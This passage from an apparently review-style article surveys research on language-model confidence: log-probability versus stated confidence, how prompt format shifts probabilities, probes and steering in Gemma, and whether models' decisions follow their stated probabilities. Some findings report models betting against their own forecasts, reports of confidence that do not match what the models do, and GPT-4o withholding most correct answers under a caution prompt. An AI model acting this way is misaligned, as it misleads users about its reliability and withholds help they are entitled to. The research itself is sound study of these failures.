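Most of the difference came from the instructions. Adding an instruction to give only a short answer had a large effect, while moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply had little. Confidence also depended on which prompt had produced the answer. Kim and Kang used two different prompts to collect two answers to each question from the same model. When the question was then presented without either prompt, the model gave both answers nearly the same log-probability confidence.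 When it was presented in one of the original prompts, the answer from that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

Changing the instructions can produce a large rise in a model's log-probability confidence even when the model advises nobody. A study that only compared confidence after a plain question with confidence after a request for a recommendation could easily mistake such a rise for distortion caused by committing to a recommendation.

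A request for verbal confidence can also be ambiguous. In one prompt from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. The model has to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident it is "about the answer to the yes/no question" of whether the stamp is in the yellow case. It could reasonably give a low rating because it can't tell whether the answer is yes or no, or a high one because it is sure that the question has no definite answer.

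Asking for more than one number can make reports less extreme. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models judge how likely a statement was, either with a single estimate or with five estimates and a weight for each. Taking the weighted average of the five reduced the share of reports at the very ends of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points across all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some set-ups it also made the models respond less to new evidence, by as much as 13.7 points. The statements had no known probabilities, so nobody can say which reports were more accurate.

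### One event or two options

A model can also state different probabilities when asked about a single claim than when asked to divide its confidence between competing claims. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate this with a model that is 90% confident a man was born in 1980 when asked about that year, but also 90% confident he was born in 1990 when asked about that year instead. They call this suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the question. Listing both years and requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% would prevent the contradiction, but the probabilities could still be wrong.

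Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, compared the two formats on problems with exact answers. In one problem, someone draws an object at random from four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects. A sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.5 for objects in the respective groups. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. The chance that the object came from one of the first two groups is 110/158.5, or about 0.694.

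Jev, a hosted service that returns probabilities, received this problem in two forms. When asked for the probability of the event, it gave 0.84. When asked to divide probability between the event and its opposite, it gave the event 0.97.

Chen and Li then applied a fixed decision rule to each report. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a loss of 0.10, so answering "yes" is worthwhile only if the event has a probability of at least 0.90. At a reported probability of 0.84, the rule is to decline, which happens to be correct. At 0.97, the rule is to answer "yes", which has a true expected loss of 0.306, about three times the loss from declining.

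Across 1,000 such problems, the change of format changed the action for Jev in 32.8%. Random variation can't explain this. Repeating an identical request moved Jev's reports by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.194 for the change of format. Three small open models gave very different results:

| System | Average gap between formats | Actions changed | Average loss, event format | Average loss, two options |
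|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.194 | 32.8% | 0.097 | 0.171 |
| Kev-4B | 0.063 | 14.9% | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.113 | 34.2% | 0.254 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, base version | 0.214 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Jev did much worse with two options. Its event reports led to an answer in only 62 of the 1,000 problems, so in at least 266 of the 328 changes, the two-option format turned a refusal into an answer. The two-option format slightly reduced the losses for Kev and for the instruction-tuned Qwen, so it isn't worse in general. The base version of Qwen had the largest gap between formats, but its action never changed because all its reports stayed in the range where the rule declines to answer.

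A system can report similar probabilities in both formats and still be inaccurate. Kev's two reports were the closest together among the four systems, but they differed from the true probability by 0.294 on average, compared with 0.186 for Jev's.

Both of Jev's formats, including the one called "Choice", asked for probabilities. Jev recommended nothing, and the researchers used a rule to choose every action, so the experiment didn't directly test whether giving advice distorts a probability. It does show that a large shift can occur without the system giving advice or making a decision. Jev's average gap of 0.19 falls within the range of 0.10 to 0.27 that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found when they added a decision to a request for a probability. The systems and measures differ, so this doesn't show that the decision had no effect in their study.

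Small formatting details may account for some of these gaps. When Chen and Li reversed the order of "yes" and "no" for the instruction-tuned Qwen, along with the labels attached to them, the model's probability of "yes" fell by 0.19 on average. The order of "treat" and "don't treat" in a request for advice could have a similar effect, so a careful experiment would randomize it.

Averaging the two reports is an obvious remedy, and it is guaranteed to give a better expected Brier score than picking one of them at random, though not necessarily a better decision. In the example, the average of 0.84 and 0.97 is 0.905, which is just high enough for the rule to produce a "yes". Across the 1,000 problems, averaging gave Jev a loss of 0.0989, slightly worse than the 0.0965 from asking about the event alone.

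## Does stated confidence measure correctness or readiness to stand by an answer?

When a model states 80% confidence in an answer, the number may measure how likely the answer is to be correct, which is the obvious reading, or how ready the model is to stand by it. These usually rise together, because a good model stands by answers that are probably right. But if stated confidence mostly follows readiness, a stated probability could be skewed towards the option the model would recommend, even before it makes a recommendation.

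### Answer, confidence, then a decision

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, who also led the experiments on visible first answers, tested this in 2026. He put each question to a model in three separate requests:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It sees the question and its answer again, and says how likely the answer is to be correct by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some models also gave a number from 0 to 100.
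3. It sees the question and its answer once more, and decides whether to send the answer to a user or withhold it.

The model states its confidence without being told that a decision will follow, and it makes the decision without access to the confidence it stated. Neither reply can influence the other directly, so any link between them must come from how the model assesses the question and its answer.

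Four of the models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Their questions came from SimpleQA, which Kumaran turned into a multiple-choice test with four options, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. The request for a decision included a call for caution and a warning that some questions had no correct answer. GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers with this warning and 35% without it. With the warning, it withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones.

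Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would send it. The *decision-truth gap* is the AUROC for predicting the decision to send minus the AUROC for predicting correctness. For example, GPT-4o's confidence ratings from 0 to 100 on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.84 for the decision and 0.61 for correctness, a gap of about 0.24 when calculated from the unrounded values.

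This table gives both AUROCs on SimpleQA for confidence stated as a phrase and for log-probability confidence, which Kumaran had adjusted to match accuracy on other questions.

| Model | Stated: correctness | Stated: decision | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
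| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Stated confidence was little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted fairly well whether the model would stand by its answer. The gap between how well it predicted that decision and how well it predicted correctness averaged +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, including the reasoning models discussed below. Log-probability confidence had no reliable gap on average, but the table shows gaps of 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o, so the difference between the two measures is clearer in some models than in others.

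The Gemma models' numerical ratings showed no positive gap on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 rated its confidence at exactly 100 in 98.6% of those cases, so its ratings varied too little to predict anything.

### An honest forecaster would show a gap too

A decision-truth gap can appear even when stated confidence measures only correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers 90% confidence and gets nine right, then gives another ten 60% confidence and gets six right. It sends every answer above 75% and withholds the rest.

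The model's confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because one of the confident answers is wrong and six of the doubtful ones are right. The gap is 0.30, nearly twice the average that Kumaran found, even though this model reports only the chance that each answer is correct.

The same happens with any graded estimate that a model uses to make a yes-or-no decision. The estimate can fully determine the decision without determining whether the answer is right, because that also depends on facts unavailable to the model.

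To test this explanation, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts a model's stated confidence from its log-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence. A positive remainder means the model stated more confidence than the line predicted. If stated confidence is a correctness estimate containing evidence that is not in the log-probabilities, the remainder should predict both correctness and the decision.

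When confidence was stated as a phrase, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 across the four models and two tests. It predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. In several cases the AUROC for correctness was well below 0.5, so answers given unexpectedly low confidence were, if anything, more likely to be right, yet the model was more likely to withhold them.

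Kumaran also did the reverse, removing stated confidence from log-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Log-probability confidence therefore seems to predict the decision largely because it reflects how good the answer is, while stated confidence has an extra component related to the decision but not to correctness.

The size of that component varies a lot between models. On SimpleQA, the remainder predicted Gemma 4's decisions with an AUROC of 0.77, but GPT-4o's with an AUROC of only 0.54.

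### Readiness, or a mistaken belief?

These results are good evidence that stated confidence adds little accurate information to the log-probabilities. They are weaker evidence that stated confidence measures readiness to stand by an answer instead of a belief about correctness, because a model can hold a mistaken belief and act on it.

Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the model's decision. That follows only if the noise affects what the model states but not what it decides. Suppose a model's log-probability confidence is 0.7 for each of 20 answers. It believes, for no good reason, that ten of them each have a 90% chance of being right and the other ten a 50% chance, when seven of each ten are right. It states those figures, gives the first ten answers and withholds the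 rest. The remainder then predicts the decision perfectly but doesn't predict correctness, as the readiness explanation requires. Yet the model has sincerely reported how likely it thinks each answer is to be correct.

Plausible mistakes could easily produce shared errors of this kind. On SimpleQA, when a model chose a wrong answer, it chose the one most similar to the right answer 76% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. An answer that looks right may get a high rating and be sent even if it is wrong.

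Kumaran accepts that an estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence. He concludes that stated confidence is organised more around what the model will do than around whether it is right. This describes the results well but leaves open whether the model is reporting its readiness to act or a poor estimate of correctness that also guides its actions.

Changing the stakes would help separate an estimate of correctness from readiness to stand by an answer. Before a model states its confidence, a researcher could tell it that a wrong answer would have serious consequences or that it would hardly matter. An estimate of correctness should be the same in both cases, but a measure of readiness should fall when the consequences are serious. Kumaran varied how strongly the prompt urged caution, but only when asking for a decision, after the model had stated its confidence.

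The test also assumes that log-probabilities are a good measure of the evidence for an answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, found some support for this in simple tasks. They showed models pictures and asked, for instance, which of two patches had more contrast, so they could control how strong the evidence was.

If log-probabilities reflect that evidence, models should become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones as questions get easier. A model that gets an easy question wrong has usually been misled only slightly, so it should be less sure of that answer than of a wrong answer to a hard question. The researchers found this pattern in three visual tasks and a memory task. When the models could abstain, they were also close to optimal at withholding doubtful answers. The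 full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning, so log-probabilities may measure evidence less faithfully on harder questions.

### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 Think and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. He gave them the same two tests and two harder ones, including Humanity's Last Exam, on which their accuracy ranged from 7% to 32%. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, and the median gap was again 0.16.

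Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest positive gaps, 0.04 on SimpleQA and 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, and neither was clearly different from zero. Its stated confidence was also well calibrated on those tests, with errors of about 0.02 and 0.01. A large gap is therefore not inevitable, at least on questions a model finds easy.

The honest-forecaster explanation is much harder to rule out for these models, because log-probabilities are a worse measure of their uncertainty. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so it may give the final token a probability close to 1 even if it was very uncertain earlier. To reduce this problem on two of the tests, Kumaran cut off the reasoning 95% of the way through and asked for the model's current answer. The average probability of the leading option was still above 0.99.

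He could obtain log-probability confidence for only seven of the 16 combinations. In four of those, it was worse than stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting such a weak measure could leave plenty of evidence about correctness in the remainder.

Kumaran therefore also removed the effect of whether the answer was right. The remainder kept a median of about 87% of its ability to predict the decision, with individual cases ranging from 36% to 98%. But for the calibrated model in the earlier example, the remainder would keep all of that ability. Right answers can still differ in how likely they seemed to be right, and that model sends every right answer it rated 90% and withholds every one it rated 60%.

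### What happens inside the model

The link between confidence and the decision also appears in a model's internal activity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* located the signal behind stated confidence just after the model answers, before anyone asks how confident it is. When the researchers inserted the activity at that point from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, even though the question and answer had not changed.

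Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activity at the same point. A probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Results for Gemma 3 were almost the same (0.95 and 0.64). The AUROC for Gemma 4's decision was only 0.68 using activity at the end of the question, before the model had processed the answer options or its own answer.

A probe might predict whether the model will send the answer even if the model hasn't decided yet. The request for a decision had the same wording for every question, and these models always gave their most probable reply, so only the question and the answer could make one decision differ from another. The model had read both by the time Kumaran recorded its activity, and a good summary of them in that activity might be enough for a probe to predict the decision.

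The 0.94 and 0.66 figures also aren't directly comparable. The decision depends entirely on the model, but if the model doesn't know whether an answer is correct, its activity can't reveal that.

*Steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, is better evidence because it can show that the activity affects the decision. Kumaran found the pattern that separated high stated confidence from low and removed the part it shared with log-probability confidence. He then added or subtracted the rest while Gemma 4 was deciding. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, but steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering.

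So the pattern that distinguishes stated confidence from log-probability confidence can change what Gemma 4 does. We can't tell from this whether the pattern represents readiness to stand by an answer or a belief about whether the answer is correct, since changing either should change the decision. Kumaran could not run the same test on Gemma 3 because its patterns for the two kinds of confidence were too similar to separate.

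In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, log-probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in Gemma 3's stated confidence on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. But stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as log-probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. On Kumaran's version of SimpleQA, the AUROC for the same model's stated confidence was only 0.56. Stated confidence can therefore be quite informative about correctness, but how informative depends on the questions.

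### Does confidence drive the decision?

An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, first published March 2026), gives more direct evidence about cause and effect. Models answered four-option questions, then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its log-probability confidence from the first round predicted where it would abstain much better than question difficulty did.

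The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

This is a very large effect, but the steering pattern makes it hard to interpret. The researchers built the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where it preferred that answer only slightly. The pattern therefore includes the inclination to abstain. This makes it less surprising that adding the pattern changed how often the model abstained, and less clear that the change came from the model's confidence in its answers. Kumaran's later experiment avoids this problem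 because he built its steering pattern from activity recorded before the model was told it could withhold an answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they accounted for log-probability confidence. Yet stated confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran later examined this pattern in more detail.

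In another part of the study, they told models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident. An obedient and perfectly calibrated model that was 80% confident would answer at any threshold below 80%. GPT-4o was much more cautious. The researchers' fitted formula for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is roughly:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

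At 80% confidence, this comes to about 46%. So if someone told GPT-4o to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, it would abstain on more than half of the questions for which its log-probability confidence was 80%. The confidence researchers measure may not be quite the same as the confidence a model acts on.

The instruction also changed the measured confidence. When the researchers measured log-probability confidence in the same prompt as the threshold, that confidence already reflected the instruction, and knowing the threshold added almost nothing to their prediction of whether the model would abstain. The probabilities of the five options must add up to 100%, so anything that makes abstaining more probable must make the answers less probable, even if the model's estimate of whether its answer is right stays the same. This is a simpler explanation than a decision distorting that estimate.

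### Behaviour that contradicts stated confidence

Other kinds of behaviour match stated confidence much less closely. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often bet against their own stated confidence. They sometimes failed to use a search tool to check answers they had rated doubtful, but used it for answers they had rated nearly certain. When users challenged them, they defended low-confidence answers and gave up high-confidence ones.

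If stated confidence measured a general readiness to stand by an answer, it should have predicted whether a model would defend that answer. These failures suggest that the link Kumaran found may be partly specific to his task. His requests for confidence and for a decision differed only at the end, so a model could easily respond to both in similar ways. Betting and using a search tool are more complicated, and a model might get them wrong even if its confidence were an honest estimate.

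Both of Kumaran's requests also described the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers labelled as their own, so some of the confidence he measured may have come from the label. Crediting the same answer to someone else in one request but not the other would show whether the label partly explains why the two replies are related.

### A probability that leans before the advice

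The models in Kumaran's experiment stated their confidence before they learned of the decision, so making the decision can't have changed the number. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a recommendation distorts a probability. But the models had already committed to an answer when they stated their confidence, and the results are compatible with that commitment having affected the number. The results suggest that a model's stated confidence may already reflect a disposition to act on the answer.

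If this carries over to advice, asking for the probability before the recommendation would not be enough to keep the two independent. A model that leans towards treating a patient might state a higher chance of illness even if nobody has mentioned treatment. It would give much the same number with or without a request for a recommendation, so comparing the two numbers would not reveal the distortion. Showing that both were too high would require comparing them with how many patients turned out to be ill.

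Advice would also be a more revealing test than trivia. The more likely a trivia answer is to be correct, the more ready a model should be to give it, so readiness and correctness are hard to separate. They differ for the patient with a 0.3 chance of illness, who is probably healthy but should still have the treatment. If a researcher described the consequences of treating and not treating only after the model had given its probability, that description could not bias the probability towards the recommendation it favours, although the model might still assume the consequences that are usual in medicine.

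## Probabilities and decisions asked for in separate conversations

One way to stop a recommendation from affecting a probability is to ask for them in *separate contexts*, meaning two conversations, so that neither reply is part of the input for the other. Several groups have done this with language models, most of them to test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. That question differs from whether giving advice changes those probabilities, but studying it helps show which mismatches between probabilities and decisions need another explanation.

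### Why researchers separate the requests

Asking people what they believe can change what they do next. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on this problem by Croson (2000) and by Blanco and colleagues (2010). Blanco and colleagues studied hedging. Someone who is paid both for winning a bet and for forecasting accurately can bet on a horse and then forecast that it will lose, so that they earn something either way.

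The concern in Croson's case was that stating a belief would change a later action, whereas an adviser's recommendation may change the belief the adviser states. Separate conversations prevent both effects, and they are much easier to arrange for a model than for a person, because a person remembers the first question.

### Three tests on medical diagnoses

The paper has also appeared under the title *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Yamin and colleagues described patients to GPT-5, with either minimal or high reasoning, and to DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it either said whether the patient had the condition or deferred. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases of each and five repetitions.

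Nobody knows how bad a model considers each kind of mistake, so the researchers looked for tests that a rational decision-maker would pass however it weighed those mistakes. One test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to decide. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, 30 of them are ill, and it diagnoses illness in 20 of the 100. If the model knew nothing more about these patients, about 6 of those 20 should be ill. If 12 are ill, the diagnoses drew on information missing from the stated probability.

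All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, but by very different amounts. The table shows how much knowing the true outcome improved predictions of the model's decision when the researchers already knew its stated probability, with zero counting as a pass.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
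| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

A model can fail this test without misreporting what it believes, because its reports are noisy. A model's stated probability for the same patient typically varied by about 0.1 between repetitions. If its underlying estimate is 0.4 but it states 0.3 because of this noise, its decision in the other conversation will still reflect 0.4, and the outcome will help predict that decision.

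Adding the patient's description to the prediction shrank most of the gains, but 12 of the 16 remained statistically significant. Yamin and colleagues interpret these 12 as inconsistency that the description doesn't explain. This can't be right, because the models were given only the description. Once an analysis fully accounts for it, the outcome can't help predict the decision. The remaining gains probably mean that the prediction method missed something in the descriptions.

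The models did better on the second test, which checks whether a higher stated probability makes a positive diagnosis more likely. In comparisons of "yes" with "no", the only significant violations came from Llama on diabetes, in half the comparisons. The models did worse on deferral. As the stated probability rises, a model should become more willing to defer than to rule the illness out, but DeepSeek violated this in 30% of comparisons for heart disease and for fever. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations at all.

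These diagnoses are only loosely related to advice. The prompt defined "yes" to mean that the patient was *likely* to have the condition, so the model was again giving a rough probability. It could answer "no" for a patient with a 0.3 chance of illness and still recommend treatment.

### Telling a model what is at stake

The third test is whether the stated probability stays the same when the stakes change. The original paper changed only the scoring rule, telling models that their reports would be scored by squared error or absolute error. The follow-up, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), stated the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, then asked for the probability alone.

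This table combines results from the two papers. The first column shows how much a model's reports vary when the request stays the same. The other columns show how much its reports typically differ from its ordinary ones when the request changes.

| Model | Nothing changed | Squared-error scoring | Costs of errors stated | Told to use Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
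| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the scoring rule made no difference beyond ordinary variation, and the results for absolute error were almost the same. This is reassuring because absolute error rewards dishonesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting 0. The models did not respond to this incentive.

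Stating the costs changed the models' probabilities. After allowing for ordinary variation, the shift was roughly 0.05 for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 0.2 for Llama. The costs contained no information about the patient, so a rational forecaster would not have changed its probabilities. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the probabilities given alongside costs also did worse on the first test, by 2.5 to 11.3 percentage points, which suggests that they reflected less of the information the models used in their decisions.

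The experiment by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues introduced the costs and the decision together, so the costs could account for a good part of the shift they found, even without any decision. The follow-up doesn't fully separate the costs from the decision, because its prompt described what would happen "if you defer" or if the model predicted wrongly, and a model might have chosen a diagnosis without stating it. It also doesn't report the direction of the shifts, so we can't tell whether a high cost for missing an illness pushed the estimates up, as it would if models shaded their estimates towards the safer error, as people do.

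### Working back from decisions to costs

In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues also used each model's decisions to infer the costs it acts on, as one can infer a patient's costs from their threshold for accepting a biopsy. They fitted the three costs that best explained the model's decisions, using the probabilities it had stated in other conversations. They then counted how many decisions matched those costs.

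In some conversations, the model also received a probability before it decided, either its own earlier estimate or the true figure calculated from the data.

| Model | No probability given | Own earlier estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

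GPT-5 with high reasoning followed a single rule in every case when the prompt included its own probability estimate. The model was told only that someone had estimated the probability, so it can't have been defending a number it recognised as its own. Any clearly stated number seems to make the decision simpler to explain.

The number also changed the rule the models used to decide. Some models deferred on almost every patient without a number but made more diagnoses when they had one, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Some scores in the first column are therefore misleadingly high, since a model that always deferred would score 100% whatever it believed. The predicted and actual improvements from correcting a model's beliefs had a weak negative correlation of −0.26, although the correction should have helped most where the model's own estimates had led to the worst decisions.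 The correlation rose to 0.75 once the researchers allowed for the change in the implied penalties.

A probability in the conversation can change a model's decision, much as stating a belief can change a person's decision. If a model states a probability and then a decision in the same reply, the two may agree better than they would in separate conversations, even if the probability is the same as the model would have given alone.

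The relative weights that models said they would give to missed illnesses and false alarms explained only 24% to 58% of their decisions. They tended to rate a missed illness as much worse than a false alarm, but their decisions implied a smaller difference. The wording of the task may partly explain this mismatch. A model that took "likely" literally would diagnose an illness only when its probability was above 50%, which implies that the two errors are equally bad, even if the model would recommend treatment at 20%.

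Telling models which costs to use usually moved their implied costs in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. A patient who explains how much they dislike needless treatment therefore can't be sure that the advice will correctly account for this.

### Bets against a model's own forecast

The models in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* did much worse when they had to bet on their forecasts. The researchers took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was, then separately gave them $100 to bet at stated market odds.

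If a model forecasts a 70% chance of an event and the market price implies 90%, the model should consider the event overpriced and bet against it. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. With one of the two payoff rules, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been.

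Only the betting prompt gave the market price, but models adjusting their forecasts toward that price can't explain the wrong choices. A model that raised its forecast from 70% to 80% after seeing a price of 90% should still bet against the event. More likely, some models bet on whichever outcome they expected, without comparing their forecast with the price. Most of these models had passed a warm-up with a fair coin, but it couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

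When the researchers changed the payoff rule, the direction of each model's bets stayed highly correlated, at around 90%. Better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour across the study's tests. The average correlation was 0.17, which is very imprecise because it comes from only seven models.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder found much more consistency in newer models. They tested nine models on three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 requests about every case.

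Three of the requests asked how likely the event was, as a number, a phrase or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions. For kidney disease, one asked only whether to recommend screening. The rest gave a threshold, a bet or the harm from each kind of error, matched so that all three implied the same action. For example, a threshold of 20% matches a bet that wins four points or loses one. It also matches a missed illness being four times as bad as a needless screening.

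The researchers then checked whether a single number per case, which they call a latent belief, could explain all the answers. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease, calls the disease "somewhat unlikely", recommends screening at a threshold of 10% and advises against it at 20%. A belief of about 15% explains all four answers. If the model had recommended screening at 20% but not at 10%, no single belief could explain both recommendations.

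To test this, the researchers estimated a model's belief from either its probability reports or its decisions, then used that estimate to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the strongest models, a single numerical probability report provided more than 90% of this predictive power.

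Inferring the belief from many answers also deals with the noise that complicates the first medical test. Once the inferred belief was taken into account, the true outcome had little remaining connection with capable models' decisions (under 5% on average, in relative terms).

Smolin and Wilder's main measure is less strict than the betting study's, however, because it gives a model credit for being more willing to act as its belief rises, even if it uses the wrong threshold. A model that refused every bet until it was 80% sure, at odds that justified betting at 20%, would be easy to predict but would lose money. They therefore checked the thresholds separately. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another form. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they illustrate, came close to the instructed thresholds in all three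 forms.

Newer models therefore seem to act on their stated probabilities more reliably, at least in one-off yes-or-no decisions. The kidney question is also much closer to advice than the earlier diagnoses, because it is right to recommend screening to many patients who are probably healthy.

### Heavier penalties, same answers

Models can also state their uncertainty and then not use it when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure (10/11), and with a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to about 99%.

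The models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, but its choice to answer or decline matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. Telling models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. In Kumaran's experiment, however, GPT-4o withheld most of its answers after a warning that some questions had no correct option, so models' caution depends heavily on how they are prompted.

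Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the confidence each model had stated. This greatly reduced the losses, but every model's average score on this test was still negative, so declining every question would have beaten all of them. Much of the improvement probably came just from answering fewer questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues suggest that the stated confidence was useful but unused.

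Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. In that respect the models behaved correctly, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. Yamin and colleagues found that the stated probability of an illness shifted when they described the consequences of a misdiagnosis, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues report averages, which can stay flat while individual estimates move up and down, whereas the medical study measured movement in either direction. Wang and colleagues also studied confidence in an answer rather than the probability of an illness.

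Wang and colleagues used two kinds of prompt, one asking for the decision alone and one asking for both the decision and the confidence. To test whether deciding affects confidence, they would also have needed a prompt asking for the confidence alone.

### The same probability in different words

A model's advice can change even when the prompt gives it the probability. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, each with a stated chance of success. One version of a prompt might mention a 60% chance of a good outcome, and another a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models replied "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

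Switching from gain to loss wording changed the advice in 32.4% of cases. The rate was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 63.3%, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test on three models, repeating an identical prompt changed the advice 7.1% of the time, while changing the wording did so 34.3% of the time, so random variation explains little of the effect.

Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertainty under the gain wording to advising against the action under the loss wording. Some of these changes may be defensible, because most scenarios didn't fully describe what the user cared about, and someone who asks about the chance of failure may be more worried about failing.

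The simplest remedy, stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt, worked best. It reduced the share of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between identical prompts. Instructing the model to look past the wording reduced the share only to 22.8%.

The models also rated the action's risk in the same reply as the advice. The loss wording raised this rating by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%. The rating and the advice therefore moved in the same direction, although the stated probability had not changed. Zhang and colleagues did not ask for the rating on its own, so the advice may have affected the rating, or the wording may have affected both.

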